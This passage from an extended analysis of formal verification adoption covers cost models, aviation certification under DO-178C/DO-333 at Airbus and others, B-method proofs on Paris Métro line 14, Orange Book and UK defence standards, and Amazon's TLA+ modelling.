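A hypothetical project shows how these costs compare. Its formal verification team is as large as Intel's was for the Core i7, and all the prices are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Formal team | 20 person-years at $250,000 | $5 million |
| Engineers working on the respin | 100 people for three months at the same rate | $6.25 million |
| New masks and samples | Assumed | $10 million |
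| Profit lost through three months' delay | Assumed | $20 million |
| **Total cost of one respin** | | **$36.25 million** |

If the proofs replace no testing, they must lower the probability of a respin by about 14 percentage points to pay for themselves ($5 million / $36.25 million = 0.138). If they replace a testing team that would have cost $4.5 million, the extra cost is $500,000, and a reduction of 1.4 points is enough. If they prevent a recall like Intel's, which cost $475 million, they pay for the full $5 million by lowering the probability of the recall by about one point.

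The case for formal verification is weaker for companies that expect to revise their chips anyway. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins. If engineers can correct a bug in a respin they have already scheduled, formal verification beforehand saves them little. It pays off when it makes a respin unnecessary or catches a fault that would otherwise have reached customers.

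## Proofs that regulators accept in place of tests: aircraft and railways

Intel could stop testing part of a processor as soon as its own managers trusted the proofs. A company that writes aircraft software can't decide this alone, because an aviation authority must accept its evidence before the aircraft may carry passengers. If the authority accepts a proof in place of tests or reviews it would otherwise require, the company earns certification credit. Without credit, the proof replaces no required tests, so T in the adoption inequality is zero.

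Suppose unit tests for a program would take 1,000 person-days and proofs of the same functions would take 700. If the regulator still requires the tests, the proofs add 700 person-days to the project. If it accepts the proofs instead, and justifying them takes another 100 person-days, the manufacturer saves 200.

Proof could save aircraft makers a great deal of testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) cites a NASA estimate that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. It also reports that no fatality since 1992 had been blamed on software that failed to implement its requirements. Conventional methods had apparently made such faults very rare, which left little room for proof to lower the risk further. Makers also don't need proof to enter the market, because they can get their software certified with tests alone.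 The case for proof in aviation therefore depends mainly on how much testing it saves.

### What the aviation standard requires

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued it in late 2011 to replace DO-178B, from 1992. The standard divides software into five levels according to the worst effect of a failure. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level E covers those with no effect on safety. The developer must provide evidence for a set number of objectives, from 71 at level A to none at level E.

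Developers turn high-level requirements into low-level requirements, which describe what each function must compute. From these they write source code and compile it into an executable program. DO-178B provided only for tests as evidence that the executable program met its requirements. It also required developers to measure how much of the code their tests had exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program checks that the aircraft is on the ground and that a lever is raised, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

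DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal verification to replace some of these tests. Developers can use deductive proof, model checking or abstract interpretation (the theory behind sound static analysis). They can prove that source code meets its low-level requirements instead of running unit tests, or calculate a program's longest running time instead of trying to measure it.

Some tests remain compulsory. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper describing the draft supplement, Brown, Delseny and colleagues expected tests to remain the primary check on the executable program. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues add in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that tests on the real computer expose hardware faults, which matters because Airbus often develops a new aircraft's hardware and software together, almost from scratch.

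A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces the measurement of how much code the tests exercised with four other checks. A small Airbus function illustrates them. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, gives the function's contract as an example. The function reads a hardware register containing a "busy" bit and an "error" bit, and reports on a data transfer. It must return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if only the error bit is set, and "OK" if neither is set.

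| Check | What the developer must show | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of each requirement | The proof covers every case, and every assumption behind it is justified | The proof covers all values of the register, assuming that the model of the register is right |
| Complete requirements | Every input has a required output | The three cases cover all four combinations of the two bits |
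| Data flow | Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | The answer depends only on the register |
| Extraneous code | No code lacks a requirement | A reviewer looks for code that can never run |

If the engineers had forgotten the third case, the proof would succeed even if the function returned "busy" after every successful transfer. The second check is there to catch such an omission. It can't detect that the program lacks a function it needs, so people still have to review the requirements.

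The developer must also show that what it proved about the source code still holds for the compiled program. Airbus first did this by analysing the compiler's output and later adopted CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof.

Finally, the developer has to qualify the proof tool by giving the authority evidence that it is dependable. The tool's method must be sound. Souyris and colleagues explain that under DO-178B, engineers qualified a tool by running it on representative cases and checking the answers. The authority's trust in an exhaustive proof therefore rests partly on ordinary tests of the program that produced it.

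Qualification covers a tool only with particular settings on a particular kind of machine, so a company may have to repeat it many times. Airbus automated the repetition, but few others had any experience of qualifying formal tools. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study it commissioned in 2014 for that reason.

### Airbus replaces unit tests

Airbus began its research in 1996, fifteen years before DO-333. Randimbivololona (2004) gives cost as a main reason in *Deploying formal methods*. Testing needed expensive equipment and test software, and it could not easily establish some properties, such as the most memory a program could ever use. The software on an Airbus had also grown from 23 kilobytes on the A300B to 12 megabytes on the A330 and A340. The company wanted tools that ordinary avionics developers could use, that fitted its existing process and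 that paid for themselves early.

*Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) reported an experiment with Caveat, a tool that proves properties of C programs, and concluded that it could significantly reduce the testing needed under DO-178B. Airbus began using the technique on its A380 projects in 2001 and later used it on the A400M and A350.

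Airbus calls the technique unit proof, after the unit tests it replaces. An engineer writes a contract for each C function during detailed design, then codes the function and gives both to the proof tool. The tool checks each function separately, so it can miss errors where one function was written with a wrong assumption about what another does. Airbus still relies on integration tests to catch those errors.

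DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, and the applicant had to persuade the authority to accept them. Airbus did so by arguing that its contracts covered all the behaviour of the code. According to *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006), Airbus changed only the detailed design and unit verification stages of its development cycle.

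Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors included an Airbus certification expert, report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. They give no figures for Airbus. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, half of them at Airbus, gave a less favourable account in 2018. Verification still accounted for about 70 per cent of development costs, and the effect of formal techniques on efficiency had so far been limited. Engineers wrote most designs in informal pseudocode, then spent considerable effort preparing them for the proof tools.

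Airbus responded by changing its design process. Engineers now write architecture and low-level requirements in formal languages, and tools use these to generate code templates, proof inputs and parts of the tests. For one small component, engineers wrote 22 per cent of the design, code and verification data by hand and generated the rest. The company aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent but hadn't reached that target by 2018. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues were confident of a 50 per cent gain on two medium-sized projects, though they had no definite measurements yet.

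By 2019, the proofs themselves were largely automatic. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) describes three new products with 3,315 C functions between them. Airbus proved 98.5 per cent of these functions and tested the rest. Engineers had to write loop annotations for about 10 per cent and finish a proof by hand for only 2.3 per cent. About 60 developers had used the process, each after 12 days of training.

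Airbus had by then made the process compulsory for all new avionics software it develops in-house. Some developers still wrote the code before the contract, which defeats part of the purpose, because a contract copied from the code may repeat its mistakes. Airbus reported that the projects kept to schedule and that authorities accepted its plans, but it didn't publish a comparison of final costs.

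Astrée, a sound static analyser, can rule out run-time errors in a complete program. Airbus had previously tried to do this through coding rules, tests and reviews. Astrée's developers specialised it for control programs that Airbus generates from diagrams, and by 2009 it could analyse 500,000 lines of such code with almost no false alarms. At Airbus it replaced human reading of the code and supported unit proof by checking assumptions that the separate proofs relied on. Moy and Ledinot don't count it as a replacement for testing there.

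### Dassault and Rockwell Collins

The French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation tried formal verification on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. The software contained several hundred assertions, most of which required a value to stay within a range. Engineers had to show that even abnormal inputs could not violate them. Dassault considered testing too costly and inconclusive for this, so people had checked the assertions by hand, which took about one person-month per release.

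According to Moy and Ledinot, a static analyser proved about 85 per cent of the assertions, and a second tool proved the rest with automatic provers. Setting this up took a specialist about one person-month, so Dassault gained nothing on the first release. Each later release saved roughly a person-month, until a major change to the algorithms required the specialist again. These savings came from replacing manual analysis, so they are little help in estimating how much testing a proof can save.

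Rockwell Collins, an American avionics maker, spent two decades trying out formal verification. *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (Miller, 2012) describes this work from 1992 onward. Early studies used a proof assistant to look for designs that could confuse pilots about what the flight guidance system was doing. Later ones applied model checkers to designs that engineers had drawn in Simulink, a commercial modelling tool. The company and the University of Minnesota built software to translate these designs automatically. After using the software on three industrial systems, Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010) concluded in *Software Model Checking Takes Off* that formal verification works on real systems when automated tools support it.

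Turning this into certification credit was harder. After DO-333 appeared, NASA expected companies would need more guidance to use it. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller therefore applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same flight guidance system to show what evidence each could provide. They made clear that this was not a complete certification. The case studies show that the evidence can be produced, but not whether doing so would have saved Rockwell Collins money.

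Formal verification may be more widely used than its reputation suggests. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* notes that companies often keep their tools private, and that some techniques go unrecognised because they have new, "model-based" names.

### A railway buyer that asked for proof

European railway standards name formal proof more directly. EN 50128 covers software for railway control and protection. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023 and also replaced a separate standard for software on trains. EN 50128 and EN 50716 both use safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the highest. EN 50128 lists formal proof as "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer may leave it out but must then explain its choice of alternative techniques, and an independent assessor reviews that explanation.

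Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains, is the best-known example. Its builders used the B method, in which engineers start with an abstract description of a system and turn it into code through a series of proved steps. The description might represent the occupied sections of track as a set, and allow a train to enter a section only if that section isn't in the set. A later step could replace the set with an array with one bit for each section. The engineers must then prove that every operation keeps the array in agreement with the set. For each step, B tools generate the statements that must be proved, called proof obligations, and prove as many as they can automatically.

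For line 14, the engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, from which they produced 86,000 lines of safety-critical code in the programming language Ada. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised B, reported in 2006 that this generated about 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved roughly 92 per cent of them automatically, and engineers proved the remaining 2,250 or so with the tools' help in about seven person-months. The builders ran no unit tests on this code and relied on the proofs and on tests of the whole system.

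The makers reported that neither those tests nor the on-site trials revealed a bug in the proved software, and that none had appeared in service. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), an article by CLEARSY, the company that sells the main B tool, still presents the line as a success. It quotes a manager at RATP, the Paris transport operator, who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time". Both CLEARSY and RATP had an interest in praising the software, but over 25 years of carrying passengers on a driverless line would have given a serious fault many chances to appear. The record can't show how well conventionally tested software would have done in the same place.

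Proof took less work on later projects. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, gives Abrial's figures for a second system, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. The shuttle's software had 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. Engineers had to help with only 3.3 per cent of the obligations, which took 4.6 person-months. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* confirms that the software had to meet SIL 4.

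The same message breaks down the work on New York's Canarsie line, whose on-board safety software alone was larger than all the safety software on line 14. Formalising the requirements took 28 person-months, while refining them into code, completing the proofs and functional testing took nine each. Writing the specification (S in the adoption inequality) therefore took about three times as much work as completing the proofs by hand (the interactive part of P).

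RATP, as the buyer, played a large part in this history. Bonvoisin, who led its safety and reliability division, traces RATP's use of formal methods to SACEM, the first computerised train protection system on the RER A suburban line, in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017). RATP then promoted B, supported its tools and required proof for line 14. Proof now gave suppliers market access (the term A) as well as savings on tests.

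RATP also kept enough expertise to judge the proofs it was paying for. Its engineers later developed a method called PERF, which translates a supplier's finished code into a formal model and proves safety properties of the model. RATP could then ask for formal evidence even from suppliers that didn't use B. A buyer without such experts would have needed the supplier or an outside assessor to judge whether the specification was strong enough.

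RATP had good reason to make the effort because, as operator of the line, it would have had to deal with the accidents, delays and repairs that faulty software caused. A supplier might have borne only part of that loss, so its share, s, could have been too small to justify proof on its own. By making proof a condition of the contract, RATP gave the supplier a stronger incentive to provide it.

### Why cars are different

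Cars have a similar standard, ISO 26262, which assigns safety requirements to one of four levels, from A to D. For checking individual software units at levels C and D, it recommends formal verification but "highly recommends" static code analysis and tests based on requirements.

| | Aircraft | Railways | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | DO-178C with DO-333 | EN 50128, now EN 50716 | ISO 26262 |
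| Formal proof at the top level | Allowed in place of some tests | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Who must accept the evidence | Aviation authority | Independent assessor, safety authority and often the buyer | Mainly the maker and its customers |

Little has been published about formal verification in production cars. Researchers have studied the subject, as in Todorov's (2020) Paris-Saclay doctoral thesis, *Automotive embedded software design using formal methods*, but no car maker seems to have published figures like those from Airbus or line 14. Some may use the techniques privately. With so little direct evidence, any explanation of why car makers use formal verification less is partly inference.

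Cars differ most clearly in who certifies them. In the United States, car makers declare for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards requires ISO 26262. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, but ISO 26262 is voluntary there too. A car maker therefore doesn't need an authority's permission to replace a unit test with a proof, but no authority forces it to run the most expensive tests either. If it tests less than an aircraft maker would, a proof has less testing to replace, and T is smaller.

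Car buyers also have less influence than RATP. A transport operator can require proof in a contract worth hundreds of millions of euros and employ engineers to check it, which someone buying a family car can't do. A car maker could demand proof from its suppliers, but it would have to believe the benefit exceeded the higher price.

Sales volume is a poor explanation, because large volumes should make proof more attractive to car makers, especially since one software fault could lead to the recall of every car. A proof that costs 5 million dollars adds 5 dollars to the cost of each car if the maker sells a million of them. Spread over 1,000 aircraft, it adds 5,000 dollars to each, which is still small compared with the price of an airliner. Thin profit margins may nevertheless make car makers' managers reluctant to spend even 5 dollars a car on a benefit they can't measure.

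Recall costs could either encourage or discourage verification. A recall that requires a visit to a garage is expensive, but makers can now correct some faults with software updates, much as Intel reduced its losses with patches after the Pentium recall. Frequent updates and new models also increase M, because engineers must repair the proofs. All these effects are plausible, but no published figures show which matters most.

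### Standards that followed practice

Standards may not have caused adoption, because in both aviation and railways formal verification was in use before the relevant standards were published. Airbus was earning credit for unit proof almost a decade before DO-333 existed, and Line 14 opened before the first edition of EN 50128 appeared in 2001. According to Military Embedded Systems, DO-333 documents Airbus's early use of Caveat. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists Airbus, Dassault and Rockwell Collins among the organisations that helped draft the supplement, alongside American and European regulators. Companies that already used or studied formal verification therefore helped write the rules for it.

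DO-333 came too late to be the reason Airbus started using formal verification, but the earlier DO-178B had already given it one. That standard required the expensive tests Airbus wanted to avoid, and allowed an alternative if the authority agreed. Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that every formal technique Airbus had introduced by then had earned certification credit. Airbus could have used other techniques just to find bugs, but it chose ones that would satisfy an objective in the standard. In Paris, the reason for adoption was RATP's demand for proof, which came before the European standard.

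DO-333 might still have encouraged other companies to follow, since they no longer had to build a case for credit from scratch, but there is little sign of rapid change. NASA was still studying how to qualify the tools in 2016. In December 2020, the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a joint group of RTCA and EUROCAE, issued *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* to clarify how developers could claim credit for proofs about executable code. Lecomte's *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods*, published the same year, described industrial use of formal methods in general as still exceptional and listed the lack of an explicit market requirement among the usual explanations.

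A company that wants to replace unit tests with proofs under DO-333 must first formalise its requirements, train its developers and qualify its tools. Airbus could spread those costs over several aircraft programmes and many years of maintenance. A smaller supplier with one certified product might find it cheaper to keep testing, even though the regulator would now accept a proof.

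## Government requirements that failed to create a market

Airbus adopted proof because it replaced tests, and RATP's suppliers provided it because RATP insisted. From the 1980s, the American and British defence authorities also tried to require proof. They expected suppliers to follow, but few did.

### What class A1 demanded

By 1970, the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without exposing secret data to anyone not cleared to see it. Whenever test teams tried to break into an existing system, they succeeded. A panel estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure shared machines was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed a "security kernel", a small core of the operating system that checks every attempt to reach data (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Because the kernel was small,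 engineers could hope to prove something about it.

The property to prove came from a model by Bell and LaPadula, two researchers at the government-funded MITRE Corporation. In their model, users may not read data above their clearance, and a program handling secret data may not write to a file that less-cleared users can read. The second rule stops a rogue program from copying a secret into a public file.

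In 1983, the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, its criteria for judging such systems. A centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products for free and listed the results for government buyers. In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, Schafer recalls a dispute among the book's drafters over whether developers should choose requirements from a menu or meet a fixed set of ascending classes. The drafters settled on the fixed classes favoured by Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, who argued that procurement officers know how to specify purchases but not how to compare technical designs.

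The highest class, A1, required a formal specification of the design and a demonstration, using an approved tool, that it was consistent with the security model. It did not require proofs about the code. A further class, A2, was planned for that but dropped as beyond the state of the art. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills, and in one of the few completed code proofs, specialists had verified two to six lines per working day. At that rate, verifying the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP computer would have taken roughly 7 to 20 person-years.

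Boyer and Moore, who developed a leading theorem prover, called proving a design without proving its code a "travesty". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that vendors would release several new versions before anyone finished a complete proof. Early experience at the System Development Corporation supported Boyer and Moore's worry. Mathematicians and programmers there worked separately, and the programmers finished first. The mathematicians then derived the formal specification from the code, much as some Airbus developers later wrote their contracts after the code.

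### Four evaluations out of 76

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports the totals for 1984 to 1998, which count some products more than once because their makers submitted new versions.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records who did what | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces secrecy labels | 28 |
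| B2 | The system has a formal model of its security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument links the design to the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification links the design to the model | 4 |

SCOMP was the first system to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by "at best" 5 per cent compared with B3, so the company stopped its formal work and aimed for B3. That 5 per cent is the market access term, A, in the adoption inequality. If a B3 version would have brought in $40 million, for example, A1 would have added at most $2 million in sales, and Honeywell would have had to pay for both the proof and the extra machines out of that.

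Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, shows that meeting the A1 requirements was feasible. Its developers taught the programmers the formal notation and had the formal team check the code, which kept the code consistent with the specifications. They still had to write and prove specifications about three times on average before getting the level of detail right. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, seven years after development began and after five years of evaluation.

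The government also made proof harder than necessary. Developers of approved tools had to convert them to run on Multics, an older time-sharing system, just as engineers were moving to stand-alone machines. Export controls then restricted who could use the tools. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who had launched the programme, complained that the people who should have been promoting these technologies were killing them.

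### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. It began full trials with outside users only in late 1989. The trials went well and the engineers were confident of an A1 rating, although they never completed the formal top-level specification. Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

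Steven Lipner, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, was the manager responsible. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better than "living with an unprofitable offering". Some colleagues thought there were enough buyers. Lipner was defending his own decision, but he also had the strongest reason to know the sales forecasts.

The delay had made the product less attractive. By then, the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for many people sharing one machine, but customers were moving to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

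Export rules reduced the market further. The State Department's controls on systems rated B3 or A1 would probably have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. A higher rating could therefore qualify a product for some government contracts but keep it out of foreign markets, leaving A small or even negative.

### The requirement that did spread

By the late 1980s, the NSA's centre had adopted a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use systems of class C2, which did not require proof. Most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level. Agencies then complied almost automatically, because it was hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not passed.

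Even C2 was harder to reach than vendors had expected. IBM's access-control product RACF, which a draft of the Orange Book had named as a C2 candidate, was rated C1. People discussing the result at the time blamed RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the criteria did not list for the lower classes. Vendors could hardly budget for requirements that depended on evaluators' judgment. A 1988 entry in an online forum for evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

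The higher classes also guaranteed a property that few customers wanted, a problem that better proof tools could not have solved. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about stopping secrets from flowing to lower classification levels, and they had no system of military clearances. Even the Navy found a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model almost unusable in an experiment with military messages. Developers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee.

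Lipner concludes that the Orange Book failed to produce a supply of high-assurance systems but did lead vendors to add basic security controls. He leaves open whether vendors would have added those controls anyway.

### Britain prescribes proof for safety

From 1991, Britain's Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical software in military equipment, under its Interim Defence Standard 00-55. Suppliers had to provide a formal specification and design, with formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Some suppliers had objected to early drafts, saying this was unrealistic with the technology of the time.

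A system called SHOLIS tested that objection. It warns a ship's crew when wind and other conditions exceed the limits for launching or landing a helicopter. Its software came from Praxis, the British company whose formally specified toolset Craigen and colleagues had studied. King, Hammond and colleagues believed it was the first project completed under the 1991 standard (*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, 2000). Three of the paper's four authors worked at Praxis.

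The engineers wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and worked through about 150 proofs by hand with some help from tools. People checked the proofs instead of a machine, so this was not formal verification in the strict sense. Most were attempts to show that an operation was possible in every situation where the system might need it. Suppose an operation increases a number that has a fixed maximum. The proof fails when the number is already at its maximum, showing that the specification doesn't cover that case.

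The code was in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language with contracts for each routine. The SPARK tools generated about 9,000 statements to prove. Roughly a third concerned the system's functions and safety properties, and the rest ruled out run-time errors such as division by zero. The tools proved three quarters of the statements automatically, and engineers handled most of the others with an interactive proof tool.

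The project took 19 person-years and recorded 330 faults. *The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999) gives the share of faults and effort for each phase. The last column is calculated from those rounded shares.

| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 111 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 39 |
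| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 24 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 17 |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 11 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6 |

Unit tests and proofs about the specification found the same share of faults, but the unit tests took ten times as much effort. Part of the difference arises because the proofs came first, and the first thorough check of any document finds the easiest mistakes. Another comparison largely avoids this problem, because two teams worked from the same specification at the same time and with similar effort. The proof team found 50 faults in it, and the team writing test cases found four.

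The figures for code proof are less clear. Most of it was done after substantial unit testing, when fewer faults remained, and it mainly found errors that would occur only in unlikely circumstances. But it revealed one significant bug, which a developer reproduced by pressing a few buttons. Unit and integration tests found faults that the proofs could not, including rounding errors in two critical calculations. Nobody had compared the severity of the faults found in each phase, and King and colleagues admit that evidence from one project isn't conclusive. They credit part of their success to a simple design, with one program running on one processor, and doubt that proof would have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, adds that formal techniques have improved since SHOLIS.

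SHOLIS showed that a supplier could meet the standard, with proofs taking only 6.5 per cent of the project's effort. The Ministry nevertheless moved away from requiring proofs. It issued a revised 00-55 in 1997 and replaced it in 2004 with a new edition of a companion standard, 00-56. The new edition set safety goals and let suppliers choose their methods, provided they could justify them in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

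Praxis, later part of the engineering company Altran, didn't depend on this one standard. By 1992, it had used formal methods on more than a dozen significant projects in three years, including an air traffic control system for London, according to Craigen and colleagues. Its clients were usually large organisations that cared more about quality than cost, up to a point. In 1994, Praxis absorbed the company that made the SPARK tools. Britain had a capable supplier, but the standard drew few competitors into the market.

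### Common Criteria, Tokeneer and smart cards

In the late 1990s, the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European equivalent. They rate how thoroughly someone has checked a product separately from what it does, so a simple device can earn a high rating. This brought back much of the menu that Schell had opposed.

The Common Criteria traditionally grade assurance from EAL1 to EAL7. EAL6 requires a formal model of the security policy, and EAL7 adds a formal specification and high-level design, and proof that the two correspond. Like A1, EAL7 doesn't require proof of the code. The criteria describe EAL4 as the highest level that makers are likely to find affordable for an existing product line. Under the original international agreement, countries accepted one another's certificates only up to EAL4, so a maker that paid for a higher level could not count on other countries accepting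 it.

In the early 2000s, the NSA paid Praxis to find out whether higher assurance had to be so expensive. Praxis rebuilt part of Tokeneer, a system that uses smart cards and fingerprints to control entry to a secure room, to meet EAL5 requirements. It reported writing about 10,000 lines of SPARK in 260 person-days, including specification, proof and testing. That is 38 lines a day, compared with 16.5 on the toolset that Praxis built in the late 1980s with a formal specification but no code proof. The comparison is rough because the languages and products differed. Independent testers found no defects in Tokeneer, but researchers found a few after its code became public in 2008.

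Tokeneer was a demonstration, and US policy then moved away from broad security evaluations. Researchers had shown that products with Common Criteria certificates withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014, the US Common Criteria scheme declared that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and limited evaluations to narrow tests of specific features.

Smart cards were the main exception. Makers of chips for bank cards and passports regularly pay for certificates above EAL4, though seldom EAL7. The program on a card is small, and the issuer may be unable to correct it once millions of people are carrying the card. Issuers also bear much of the loss from forged cards, which makes s large, and they buy so many cards that an evaluation adds very little to the price of each. European governments agreed to recognise one another's higher-level certificates for these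 devices, which also increased A.

Mondex, an electronic purse from Britain's National Westminster Bank, had an especially strong case for proof. It stored money on the card itself, so a flaw could have let criminals create money. In 1999, it reached E6, the highest level of the older European criteria, helped by hand-written proofs in Z. Researchers later repeated the work with automated tools. Woodcock and colleagues describe one group that used a model checker to eliminate false statements before trying to prove the rest. Despite the proofs, the purse never became popular.

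### What aviation and railways had that these programmes lacked

Buyers often failed to enforce their own requirements. One developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that government agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals, but that the requirements "would be waived, watered down". A company that expects this to happen in eight contracts out of ten, for example, can recover the cost of proof from only two. In the other eight, it must compete with cheaper and newer products. An aircraft maker can't expect an authority to waive the required evidence, so it knows that any money it spends on meeting the standard will count toward certification.

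Lipner writes that the US government was also too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the specific changes it demanded. The Pentagon wanted vendors to add proof to ordinary commercial products and recover the cost from everyone who bought them. RATP was a single customer too, but it was buying a custom-built system and could pay for the proof as part of the contract.

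Evaluation also took too long for computers. A five-year evaluation matters less for an airliner or a railway line that will operate for decades, but it can take up most of a computer's commercial life. Slow evaluation made secure products expensive and outdated, so buyers chose something else. Makers then had fewer sales over which to spread the cost, which made the products even more expensive.

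Britain's standard had a different weakness. It prescribed proof, but on SHOLIS the proofs didn't replace the most laborious tests. Unit tests took a quarter of the project's effort, or about 4.75 person-years, while all the proofs took about 1.2. If the Ministry had accepted code proof in place of even a third of the unit tests, the project would have saved more effort than the proofs took, though it would still have needed some of those tests to catch the rounding errors. Airbus made its savings through this kind of substitution. Galloway and Paige's *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards* later set out a template for arguing that a proof can safely replace a test, and applied it to a proof toolset called CLawZ.

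The Ministry also did not inspect any of the SHOLIS proofs. It had to trust Praxis, which had its own independent team review the code proofs and a sample of the others. RATP, by contrast, had its own experts to judge suppliers' proofs. When a buyer can't tell a strong proof from a weak one, careful suppliers have little advantage over those that do the minimum.

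## Verification without a regulator: cloud and large software companies

Several large software companies adopted formal methods without regulatory pressure while defence agencies were moving away from requiring proof. Part of the reason is V in the adoption inequality, the value of faster or bolder changes.

Suppose a cloud service costs $40 million a year to run, and its engineers think of a change that would save 5 per cent, or $2 million. They estimate a 10 per cent chance that the change would introduce a fault costing $50 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so they leave the system alone. Then two engineers spend a month modelling the change, at a cost of about $40,000, and this cuts the chance of a fault to 1 per cent. The expected loss falls to $500,000, and the change now has an expected net gain of nearly $1.5 million in its first year. Without the model, the company would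 have avoided the fault by not making the change, but it would also have missed the saving.

A company can also sell the guarantee itself. This adds to A, the sales that depend on verification, as a mandate does, but here customers choose to buy the guarantee.

### Amazon models its designs

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, began using formal specification and model checking in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) explains why. By 2013 the storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, an error that occurs once in a billion requests would happen about every 15 minutes.

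The original motive was similar to the chip makers'. Newcombe was unhappy with the bugs that remained in successful systems he had designed or reviewed. Engineers could recover from many faults, but not from one that permanently destroyed customers' data. He had assumed that formal methods suited only tiny problems, until he read that Pamela Zave had used the modelling language Alloy to find serious bugs in a respected network design from MIT. Alloy couldn't express some of the data structures AWS needed, so he settled on TLA+. His colleagues had little time to try it until an urgent need arose.

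That need came from DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Rath, who designed its replication, had tested the code with lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest route to the fault took 35 steps. Even with only two possible events at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, so it isn't surprising that reviews and tests had missed it.

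Newcombe and colleagues list results for some of the more complex systems:

| System | Part modelled | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS, which provides virtual disks | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
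| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | Greater confidence, but one missed bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and an optimisation verified |

The missed bug violated a requirement that the system eventually do something, and the engineers hadn't asked the tool to check requirements of that kind. The people who reported these results were promoting TLA+ inside the company, but a specific fault with a trace that colleagues can follow is better evidence than the general impressions in most surveys.

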